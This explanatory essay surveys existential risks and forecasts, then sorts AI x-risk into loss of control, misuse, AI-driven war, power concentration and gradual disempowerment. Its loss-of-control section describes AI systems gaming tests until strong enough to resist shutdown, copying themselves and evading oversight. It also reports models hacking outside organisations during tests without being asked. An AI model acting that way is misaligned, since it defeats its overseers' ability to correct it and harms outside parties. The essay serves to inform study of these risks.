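Natural diseases are unlikely to cause human extinction. In *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey of the possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could do so alone. The disease would have to reach nearly everyone in the world and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

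Biotechnology is feared because people could use it to make a pathogen worse than any that nature has produced. A state might do this in a secret weapons programme, or a laboratory might release a dangerous virus by accident. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two ways civilisation could then collapse. In one, an outbreak moves so fast that food, water, power and policing break down. In the other, an infection spreads to most of humanity before anyone notices it.

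Few people would want to cause such a disaster, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did. It hoped to wipe out everyone except its own members, tried to make a biological weapon, and killed people with a nerve agent in the 1990s. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord warns that AI language models are speeding up the spread of the skills needed to make a catastrophic pathogen, which makes it more likely that a group like this will have them. He also worries about well-meaning researchers who make viruses deadlier or more contagious to study them, because viruses have escaped from laboratories more often than most people realise.

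However, a contagious weapon is hard to aim and may kill the people who release it. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that many forecasters in the 2022 tournament asked why a government or terrorist group would choose one when easier ways to kill were available. This argument is stronger for ordinary states and terrorists than for a group that wants everyone dead, and it doesn't apply to accidents.

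Defences have also improved. According to Ord, the fastest vaccine development before Covid-19 took ten years, but several Covid vaccines were ready within a year. Ord has high hopes for sequencing methods that can detect an unfamiliar organism in a patient or in waste water, and for cleaner indoor air. Both would work against unknown pathogens without helping an attacker. But governments have been slow to pay for such measures. Ord had expected a burst of spending on preparation after Covid, followed by neglect, but found that the burst never came.

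Estimates of the danger from engineered pandemics vary widely. Ord puts the risk at 1 in 30. ÓhÉigeartaigh compares this with a 2017 paper by two biosecurity researchers, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who called the likelihood of extinction from this source "extremely low" but did not rule it out. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks extinction is most plausible if one or more pathogens strike alongside other disasters.

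Mirror life is a recent addition to the list. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known organisms build their proteins from the same form. In December 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating "mirror bacteria", made from the opposite forms. They argued that the microbes that normally eat bacteria probably could not digest mirror bacteria, and that the immune systems of people, animals and plants probably could not stop them.

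If the biologists are right, mirror bacteria would be more dangerous than an ordinary pandemic in that they could attack crops and wild plants as well as people. Even survivors on a remote island might lose their food supply. The scenario resembles grey goo, but with living cells instead of tiny robots.

However, mirror bacteria did not exist when the biologists gave their warning, so their case rests on inference from ordinary bacteria. Nobody can test it directly without making the organism. ÓhÉigeartaigh includes the danger in the 2025 survey but gives no probability for it. Biologists themselves proposed the halt, which is close to what Joy called relinquishment.

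### Nuclear weapons

The explosions in a nuclear war wouldn't reach everyone, so arguments that one could cause extinction usually depend on its effects on the climate. In the scenario scientists call nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities and oilfields would rise into the upper atmosphere and dim the sunlight for years. Harvests would fail across much of the world, and most of the victims would starve in countries that no bomb had hit.

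Researchers disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2022 study which estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia over 5 billion. Another team had predicted in 2019 that less soot would form and that it would spread less widely. The models depend on assumptions about the number of weapons, their targets and the season. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that some forecasters in the tournament also distrusted the research because many of the scientists had campaigned for arms control. One forecasting team admitted that it was hard to tell whether the campaigning or the alarming results had come first.

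Even under the higher estimate, about 3 billion people would survive. The war would be an existential catastrophe only if it started a collapse from which the survivors never recovered, or left them too weak to survive a later disaster. Ord said in 2024 that there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, and no "solid story" about how it could permanently end civilisation. Forecasters pointed out that most targets would be in the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would bother to attack some inhabited places, such as isolated Pacific islands.

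These objections don't refute Bostrom's argument for including nuclear war, because it never depended on a known pathway. The climatic effects are uncertain, and he pointed out that future arms races could produce larger arsenals than the Cold War did. He also wondered whether people reduced to stone-age conditions would be hardier than other animal species. Anyone who accepts this argument still has to estimate the probability of a pathway that nobody can describe, which Ord put at 1 in 1,000 in 2020.

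The nuclear danger has grown since then. The number of warheads fell from over 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023, but Ord expected it to start rising again. New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, could not be extended beyond February 2026. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had stopped paying for it. Larger arsenals would affect Ord's estimate of the risk, which he kept low partly because of the limits of current ones.

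### Molecular nanotechnology

To Bostrom, the leading danger was that someone would deliberately release a self-replicating machine like those in the grey goo scenario. Its copies could destroy the biosphere by consuming it, poisoning it or blocking out the sun. He thought such a machine would be much easier to develop than a defence against it, which would have to work all over the planet. So for a time, the only protection would be to keep the technology from anyone who would misuse it, which would be difficult for the reasons Joy had given.

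A defence against nanotechnology weapons wouldn't remove the danger of war between states. Bostrom cites an argument that nanotechnology would make arms races less stable than nuclear weapons did. Each side would have strong reasons to build up its weapons as fast as possible and to strike first in a crisis.

The danger of an accident is easier to reduce. Engineers could avoid self-replication, make the machines dependent on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature, or design them so that almost any copying error would stop them working. Bostrom accepted this and so ranked accidents sixth. These precautions wouldn't stop someone who wanted to cause harm, and Bostrom added that military pressure might lead even responsible governments to cut corners.

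A stronger objection to worrying about the machine now is that nobody has built it. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 survey has one sentence on the subject, which calls it "atomically precise manufacturing" and describes it as theorised but undeveloped. The 2022 tournament had no separate question on extinction from nanotechnology. None of this shows that the machine is impossible, and under Bostrom's rule it stays on the list until someone shows that it is.

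Ord may still have thought nanotechnology a larger risk than nuclear war. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that his "other" row contains only five dangers. If they add up to 1 in 50, at least one of them must be 1 in 250 or more, which is four times his figure for nuclear war. The post tentatively attributes most of the 1 in 50 to nanotechnology and dystopian regimes.

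### Physics experiments

Particle accelerators smash particles together at very high energies, and some physicists have wondered whether a collision could set off an unstoppable catastrophe. It might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that converts ordinary matter into more of its own kind. It might also shift empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

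Collisions between cosmic rays remove much of this worry, because they reach far higher energies than any accelerator and have happened throughout the history of the universe, apparently without causing such a disaster. Bostrom thought that some condition other than energy might matter, and that experimenters might create it in a new way. He also argued more generally that physicists run these experiments because they don't know what will happen.

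Another passage in his paper suggests a limit to this reassurance. Bostrom warns against treating our survival as proof that the world is safe, because if a cosmic-ray collision had destroyed this part of space, nobody would be here to notice. The cosmic-ray argument is more convincing for strangelets and black holes, since we could observe the damage if they had consumed distant stars.

ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, physicists' estimates of the danger ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. With a population of 8.2 billion, the first figure implies an expected loss of 82,000 lives and the second about 160. Few people would approve an ordinary experiment expected to kill 82,000 people, so a very small probability alone does not justify dismissing the risk. But these figures were upper limits given incomplete knowledge,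 not evidence that anything would go wrong. According to the astronomer Martin Rees, the risk from current experiments is zero under the theories that physicists favour. Physics disasters remain in the 2025 survey mainly because they are possible under other theories.

### Climate change and climate engineering

Bostrom put runaway warming last. In the extreme version, warming causes changes that produce more warming until the Earth becomes as uninhabitable as Venus, where the temperature is about 450 °C. He hoped technology could counteract such a trend before it became truly dangerous.

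Ord breaks the risk from climate change into three steps: how much carbon people emit, how much warming it causes, and how much damage the warming does. The news on the first two has been fairly good. Many of the worst predictions assume the highest of four standard emissions scenarios, but by 2024 he thought the world was heading for somewhere between the two lowest.

The second step depends on climate sensitivity, the amount of warming that would result from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere from its pre-industrial level. For about forty years scientists had estimated it at 1.5 °C to 4.5 °C, and when Ord wrote his book they gave only a two-thirds chance that the true figure was in that range. That left roughly a 1 in 6 chance that it was higher, and much of the existential risk came from this possibility. In its latest assessment, the UN's climate panel narrowed the likely range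 to 2.5 °C to 4 °C and gave a 95% chance that the figure is below 5 °C.

Ord notes that cutting emissions made the world safer than it would otherwise have been, while the narrower range of estimates for climate sensitivity only showed that the danger had been smaller than people feared.

The case for keeping climate change on the list rests on extreme outcomes that remain possible. One group of modellers found that low-lying clouds could break up if carbon dioxide reached 1,300 parts per million, more than four times the pre-industrial level, which would add another 8 °C of warming, but they stressed how uncertain this was. In 2022 Kemp and other colleagues called the worst outcomes "dangerously unexplored" and argued that climate change could also make other threats worse. Ord and MacAskill both concluded that the direct risk of extinction is very low. These positions are compatible, because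 Kemp's group was mostly asking for research on cases that Ord and MacAskill consider improbable.

Climate engineering could reduce the danger from climate change or add a new one. The best-known proposal is to spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight into space. The particles fall out after a year or two, so someone has to keep replacing them. If a war or an economic collapse interrupted the work, the warming the particles had masked would return quickly, when people were least able to cope.

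It is hard to see how this could cause extinction by itself. The sudden warming would be no greater than the amount the particles had masked, and any country that still had suitable aircraft could start again. Nobody has tried the method on a global scale, and neither Ord's table nor the tournament includes a separate estimate for it.

### Surveillance and permanent dictatorship

Bostrom imagined one way a dictatorship could become permanent. A religious or ecological movement might come to dominate the world, then use advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent any uprising. He thought a small group might also take power if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals.

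Dictatorships usually fall because their subjects revolt, a foreign power defeats them, or the ruler dies and the successors quarrel. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and good enough surveillance might expose every conspiracy before it grew. It is less obvious how surveillance would settle a quarrel among the people who controlled it, although they might try to use AI for that too.

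The main doubt is whether a regime could be permanent. Suppose a regime has a 1% chance of falling in any given year, which would make it very stable by historical standards. It would have a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting ten thousand years, its yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 14,000. A regime could therefore be terrible, worldwide and much more durable than any in history without being permanent.

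Bostrom thought a government that permanently stopped technological progress was much less likely than a sudden extinction. But he gave a "substantial probability" to futures in which advanced technology served only the narrow aims of whoever had taken control.

Nobody seems to have produced a widely used estimate for this danger alone. Ord included it in his "other" row, and the tournament counted only deaths. ÓhÉigeartaigh's survey excludes dystopias because it covers only what could kill everyone. Recent discussion tends to treat permanent dictatorship as a danger of AI, as in Greaves's example of a regime that secretly uses AI to make itself impossible to remove.

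### What forecasters thought in 2022

Ord's figures are one person's judgements. He described them as showing "the right order of magnitude" and said each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* found even that surprisingly precise for such a subject. Excluding AI, his rows for human-caused dangers add up to about 9%. Nearly 60% of that total comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" rows, which cover dangers that nobody has identified or that he did not estimate one by one.

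The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, collected estimates from 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about near-term events. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams, wrote down their arguments and tried to change one another's minds. The organisers couldn't reward anyone for being right about 2100, so for distant questions they rewarded participants who correctly predicted the others' answers.

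The table gives median forecasts of the chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years) and of extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left). The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the AI figures from Hadshar, who summarised the results with the institute.

| Source of danger | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
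|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The experts in each of the first four rows are specialists in that row's subject, and there were few of them. About 30 answered on AI and 13 on nuclear weapons. The organisers left questions about the worst pathogen risks out of the main tournament because discussing them might have produced dangerous ideas. They asked them in surveys before and after the tournament instead. Only seven biology experts completed the final survey, so the 1% figure for engineered pathogens is based on very few people.

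Both groups thought a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity was much more likely than extinction, but the size of the gap depended on the cause. The superforecasters' median probability for a nuclear catastrophe was 54 times their median for nuclear extinction, while for AI the ratio was less than six. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that this is because AI could deliberately hunt down survivors, whereas a bomb or a virus can't. The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above AI as a cause of catastrophe but well below it as a cause of extinction.

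The superforecasters also disagreed with Ord about whether engineered pandemics or nuclear weapons posed the greater risk. Ord rated engineered pandemics about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters rated nuclear weapons seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. The difference between existential catastrophe and extinction is hardly enough to explain the reversal.

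Two of the biology experts' answers are hard to reconcile. They gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, yet their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing over 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. Perhaps they expected the danger to come later or from accidents. Williams suggests that some may have been thinking of an AI system releasing a pathogen, or that they hadn't connected the two answers.

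Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war. This suggests that people's general optimism or pessimism influenced their estimates, not just the evidence about each technology.

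The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report that a commenter quotes under the institute's announcement. Another commenter points to a separate survey of the public, in which people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. Experienced forecasters would probably be less swayed by the format, but the result is a reason not to read much into small differences between small numbers.

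All these forecasts were made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares 38 of the tournament's short-range questions with what happened. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was not clearly related to beliefs about extinction. The experts' better record on AI is therefore weak evidence that their estimates for 2100 are also better.

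Later revisions are less complete. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten. In May 2023 the institute asked a few tournament participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most didn't. In his 2024 talk, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, with no clear direction for pandemics or AI. He gave no new figures because he had rounded the old ones so heavily that none of the risks had moved enough to change them.

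### Why nanotechnology gave way to AI

In 2002, self-replicating nanomachines and superintelligence were both hypothetical. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but nobody has built a working assembler. By the time Ord was writing his book, AI systems had beaten the best human players at Go and other difficult games, while nanotechnologists had achieved nothing comparable.

AI moved up the list well before it became famous. In a 2008 survey of experts by Bostrom and the researcher Anders Sandberg, the estimate for extinction by 2100 was 5% from superintelligent AI and about 2% from pandemics. Ord put AI first in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so language models can't explain why researchers in this field came to worry about AI more than anything else. Arguments about what a superintelligence might do had already persuaded many of them, and progress on games made such a machine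 seem less remote.

Existential risk from AI reached a larger audience after ChatGPT. Ord says that within 16 months, leading AI scientists signed a public statement about extinction, the British government held a summit on AI safety, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration there. He said the risk had gone from "a speculative academic concern" to a major subject for governments.

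Nanotechnology still came up when tournament teams considered how an AI system might kill everyone. Some suggested that the system could build nanobots, and others that it could use biological or nuclear weapons. Bostrom asked in 2002 whether superintelligence would arrive before advanced nanotechnology. Many people now expect it to, so they think of self-replicating machines as something an AI might invent.

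## The different dangers called "AI x-risk"

Ord's table and the 2022 tournament both give AI a single row, which covers several chains of events with little in common except the technology. An AI system might escape human control, or a terrorist might use an obedient one to make a weapon. People might also lose their influence so gradually that nobody could say when it happened.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into four groups: rogue AI, malicious use, organisational failures such as accidents and leaks, and an "AI race" between companies or militaries. News reports tend to use only two groups. For example, ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) divides doomsday scenarios into those where AI controls people and those where hostile people or states use it. This division leaves out accidents, races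 and slow changes, which can happen without a hostile person or an AI that seizes power.

### Loss of control

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding results that score well on some measure, rather than by writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The measure may differ from what the developers want, so the system may learn to pursue something else.

This matters more as the system becomes more capable. Whatever its goal, money, computing power and influence would help the system achieve it, and a shutdown would hinder it. If the system could predict that people would correct it, behaving well in tests would also help, until it was strong enough to resist. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes how such a system might copy itself, evade oversight, and attack infrastructure or develop weapons. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build stronger versions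 of itself, could leave people less time to notice the problem.

There is evidence for some of the early steps. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had hacked into outside organisations during tests without being asked to. Some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the models' guardrails. The incidents show that models can act well beyond their instructions, but not that a model could hold out against people trying to stop it. According to Scribner, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, but it came out before the July disclosures. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

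### Misuse

In misuse, the AI does what its user wants. A more obedient model would be more dangerous if its user wanted to kill people, so preventing loss of control would not remove this danger.

Biological weapons are the usual example. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with research on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, progressively more harmful. Anthropic said such research could lead to better vaccines as well as a more dangerous virus, so the subject of a request isn't always enough to tell whether it is harmful. The article also describes a RAND report in which people, not an autonomous AI, release a new pathogen in several places.

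AI could reduce the skill needed for a biological attack, but most misuse of AI would fall far short of an existential catastrophe. If an AI-assisted pandemic did cause one, it would still be unclear whether to count it under AI or biotechnology.

### AI-driven war

Military automation could lead to a catastrophic war that nobody wanted, even if no AI system escaped human control. If one country automates part of its military to react faster, its rivals may do the same, because a slower force would probably lose. Each side's systems could then respond to the other's before anyone can check whether an alarm is real, causing a minor incident to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues fear this kind of accidental escalation in automated warfare.

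The most dangerous version involves nuclear weapons. RAND researchers concluded that AI could not "at present" cause their use because command and control has strict safeguards, but said this could change if militaries brought AI into the chain of decisions or if a system gained unauthorised access. If AI did start a nuclear war, the deaths would come from the bombs and the failed harvests afterwards, so the doubts about whether a nuclear war could cause extinction apply here too.

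### Concentration of power

A dictator needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. AI systems that did these jobs would refuse only if their makers had trained them to. A small group that controlled the best systems could therefore seize power with far fewer accomplices, and might use AI surveillance to keep it.

As with misuse, the AI serves someone's purposes, but here the people in charge want to rule others rather than kill them. The danger is existential only if their regime becomes permanent. AI researchers take the milder version seriously. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked 1,345 of them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. 73% answered "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control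 their populations, and the same share did so for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Neither result shows how many of the researchers expected an existential catastrophe.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future without a coup or a takeover. In their account, large institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on.

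As AI takes over this work, institutions need people less. For example, a government that raised most of its revenue from automated companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. People who lose influence in one area can lose it in others, since economic power can shape politics and culture, which affect the economy in turn. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible, and they count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe.

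Each step might look reasonable to the people taking it. A company would cut its costs by replacing its staff with AI, and might go bankrupt if it refused. The argument depends on people failing to act together while they still can. Voters could tax automated companies, spread their ownership, or reserve certain decisions for humans, and AI advisers might help them foresee the problem. Competition between states would make such rules harder to keep, but governments have agreed to limit some other profitable activities.

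The five mechanisms differ in who or what has to go wrong:

| Mechanism | Does the AI act against its users' wishes? | Does anyone want the harm? | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes | No person has to | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Misuse | No | Yes | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse |
| AI-driven war | Not necessarily | Not on that scale | Unrecoverable collapse, perhaps extinction |
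| Concentration of power | No | The new rulers want the power | Permanent dictatorship |
| Gradual disempowerment | Not necessarily | No | People survive without influence |

Anyone who uses "x-risk" to mean extinction alone has to leave out the last two outcomes. On Ord's definition both qualify.

### Sudden and accumulated catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes the risks by how disaster would happen. Under her decisive hypothesis, an overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, ends humanity or permanently cripples it. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller AI-related disruptions gradually weaken society until it can't survive a shock it might once have absorbed.

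Her example of the second path begins with harms that already exist in milder forms. Faked media and targeted manipulation make people less willing to trust what they see. Insecure AI systems spread through everyday devices and infrastructure, giving attackers more ways in. Mass surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights put further strain on society. None of these would be an existential catastrophe by itself, but each makes the others harder to deal with. Then an event such as a cyberattack that cuts off electricity over a large area triggers a crisis. A healthier society might repair the damage, but distrust and economic weakness prevent a common response, and one failure leads to the next until civilisation collapses.

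Kasirzadeh's weakest claim is that civilisation would never recover. A cyberattack leaves people, farmland and libraries intact. Kasirzadeh could be right about how AI might cause a worldwide collapse, but the collapse could still be temporary, and so not existential.

Her accumulative path is as slow as gradual disempowerment, but in her example society becomes fragile and breaks. In gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, the economy could keep growing and institutions could keep working, but no longer for people.

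*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives present AI a smaller role, arguing that it can make an existential catastrophe from another source more likely. The paper concentrates on how AI changes the balance of power, for instance between states, companies and citizens, and how it affects the information people receive. If recommendation algorithms made voters more hostile to other countries, for example, governments might find it harder to cooperate against a pandemic or back down in a nuclear crisis.

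This view doesn't require a superintelligence, or any AI more capable than the systems of 2022, but it does require an estimate of how large the effect is. Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war this century at 1 in 1,000. If he is right, AI would add 1 in 10,000 if it raised that risk by a tenth, and 1 in 1,000 if it doubled it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe the possible causal links but leave such estimates to later work. AI might also reduce some of the same risks, for example by speeding up vaccine development.

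### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a post on the social network X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that the post passed 150 million views within days. Two Anthropic researchers replied in support: Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems follow human intentions), and Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, also agreed that the danger was serious.

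Their statements are easy to run together, but they describe different events and different periods.

| Speaker | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | "by the end of the decade" | None given |
| Hubinger | AI "could kill all humans" | "within the next decade" | ">10%" |
| Marks | "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" | "in the next few years" | None given |
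| Christiano | "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "in the very near term" | "meaningful risk" |

Coxon and Hubinger described literal extinction, the death of every human being. Marks widened the claim by adding "similarly bad outcomes" in parentheses. That phrase could include a permanent dictatorship or a world in which people survive without any say in their future, which brings his statement close to Ord's definition. Readers must also judge which outcomes are as bad as extinction, and people with different values will judge differently.

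Christiano's event is wider in another way, because humanity could lose control of AI and survive. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as saying that "most people could die" if people permanently lost control of a superintelligence. A permanent loss of control could be an existential catastrophe no matter how many people survived.

The dates also differ. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Coxon and Marks were reporting what AI developers believe, while Hubinger, the only one to give a figure, offered it as his personal view.

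Some of these differences disappeared in the news coverage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted the sentence from Marks but stopped before the parenthesis, so Marks seemed to be writing only about extinction. Constantin's paraphrase also left out the parenthesis. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed all three statements in full, but its opening sentence said all three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which was Coxon's deadline, not Hubinger's. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Christiano on loss of control under a headline about extinction.

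None of the statements explains in detail how the deaths would happen. Coxon's posts suggest that he meant loss of control. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes him as expecting superhuman systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". He later wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which also suggests loss of control. Readers who pictured a terrorist using a chatbot, or a robot war, were probably picturing a different danger from the one Coxon and Hubinger meant.

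The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026), thinks Hubinger was probably referring to one type of system, an AI agent with hacking tools, few safety checks and days to work without supervision. He proposes that we stop making such agents more powerful, and he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. His description fits that summer's hacking incidents well but Hubinger's words less well, because Hubinger wrote about aligning superintelligence, which implies a worry about future systems as well as present ones.

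Other critics suspected a commercial motive, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. That motive fits Coxon poorly, since he told Axios that he had left two months before his own shares would have vested. It also doesn't affect whether the warnings are true. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, rejected the arguments themselves as "sci-fi".

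Coxon also claimed that no other human activity is as dangerous. Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* objected that the country with the largest nuclear arsenal was at war and that the world was still emitting greenhouse gases. Who is right depends on which event they mean. The 2022 superforecasters ranked AI above nuclear weapons as an extinction risk, but below them as a risk of a lesser catastrophe.

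### What "p(doom)" measures

People in the field use "p(doom)" for their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential disaster. "Doom" has no agreed definition. Scribner writes that some people mean only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists such figures, from less than 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that the definition of doom varies. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gives 10% to 20% for human extinction. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Amodei gave 10% to 25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio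 gave 20% for an outcome that "turns out catastrophic". A pandemic that killed a billion people could fit Amodei's or Bengio's description without being an existential catastrophe. Hinton and Amodei could therefore give the same number and still disagree about how likely extinction is.

Christiano's p(doom) varies widely with the event it refers to. The list's 46% figure for him comes from his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, where he gave it as the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. It combines a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 9% chance of mass death from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and a 15% chance of other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia. He put the chance that most people would die in those ten years at 20%. His p(doom) would therefore be 22%, 20% or 46%, depending on whether he was asked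 about a takeover, mass death or a ruined future.

The figures may also depend on different assumptions. Christiano's covers the period after someone builds powerful AI. Hubinger's covers the next ten years, whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence in that time. Suppose someone thinks a superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it arrives, a 30% chance of killing everyone soon afterward. Their p(doom) is 30% assuming a superintelligence arrives, and 15% for the next ten years.

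Even a clearly defined figure is still a judgement. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess". Axios similarly says that among researchers in a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas outsiders compare it with the risk they would accept from an aeroplane. The two readings are compatible, because someone who is deeply uncertain about whether an aeroplane will crash also has a good reason not to board it.

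### How surveys word the question

Surveys avoid some of this confusion because they put the same questions to many people. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. In 2023, 2,778 of the roughly 20,000 researchers it invited took part. Grace and colleagues asked each participant one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The first was how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all the participants also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

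| Event in the question | Answers and median, 2022 | Answers and median, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 149; 5% | 1,321; 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 162; 10% | 661; 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | Not asked | 655; 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 559; 5% | 2,704; 5% | 38% |

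The second row looks inconsistent with the first. An inability to control AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, yet its median is twice as high. No individual respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one of these questions. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

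However, the medians exaggerate the inconsistency. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many answers were probably exactly 5% or 10%. The share who gave at least 10% was 47% for the first question and 51% for the second, and that difference of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

A median also doesn't show how far the researchers disagree. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

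Critics often say that worried researchers are more likely to take part in these surveys. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, that about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and that people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5%. People who had thought about it a lot gave 9%. They may know more, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried. Grace and colleagues also found that senior and junior researchers gave similar estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome. Marks, by contrast, has the impression that concern rises with seniority inside AI companies, though his colleagues are a different population and see unreleased models.

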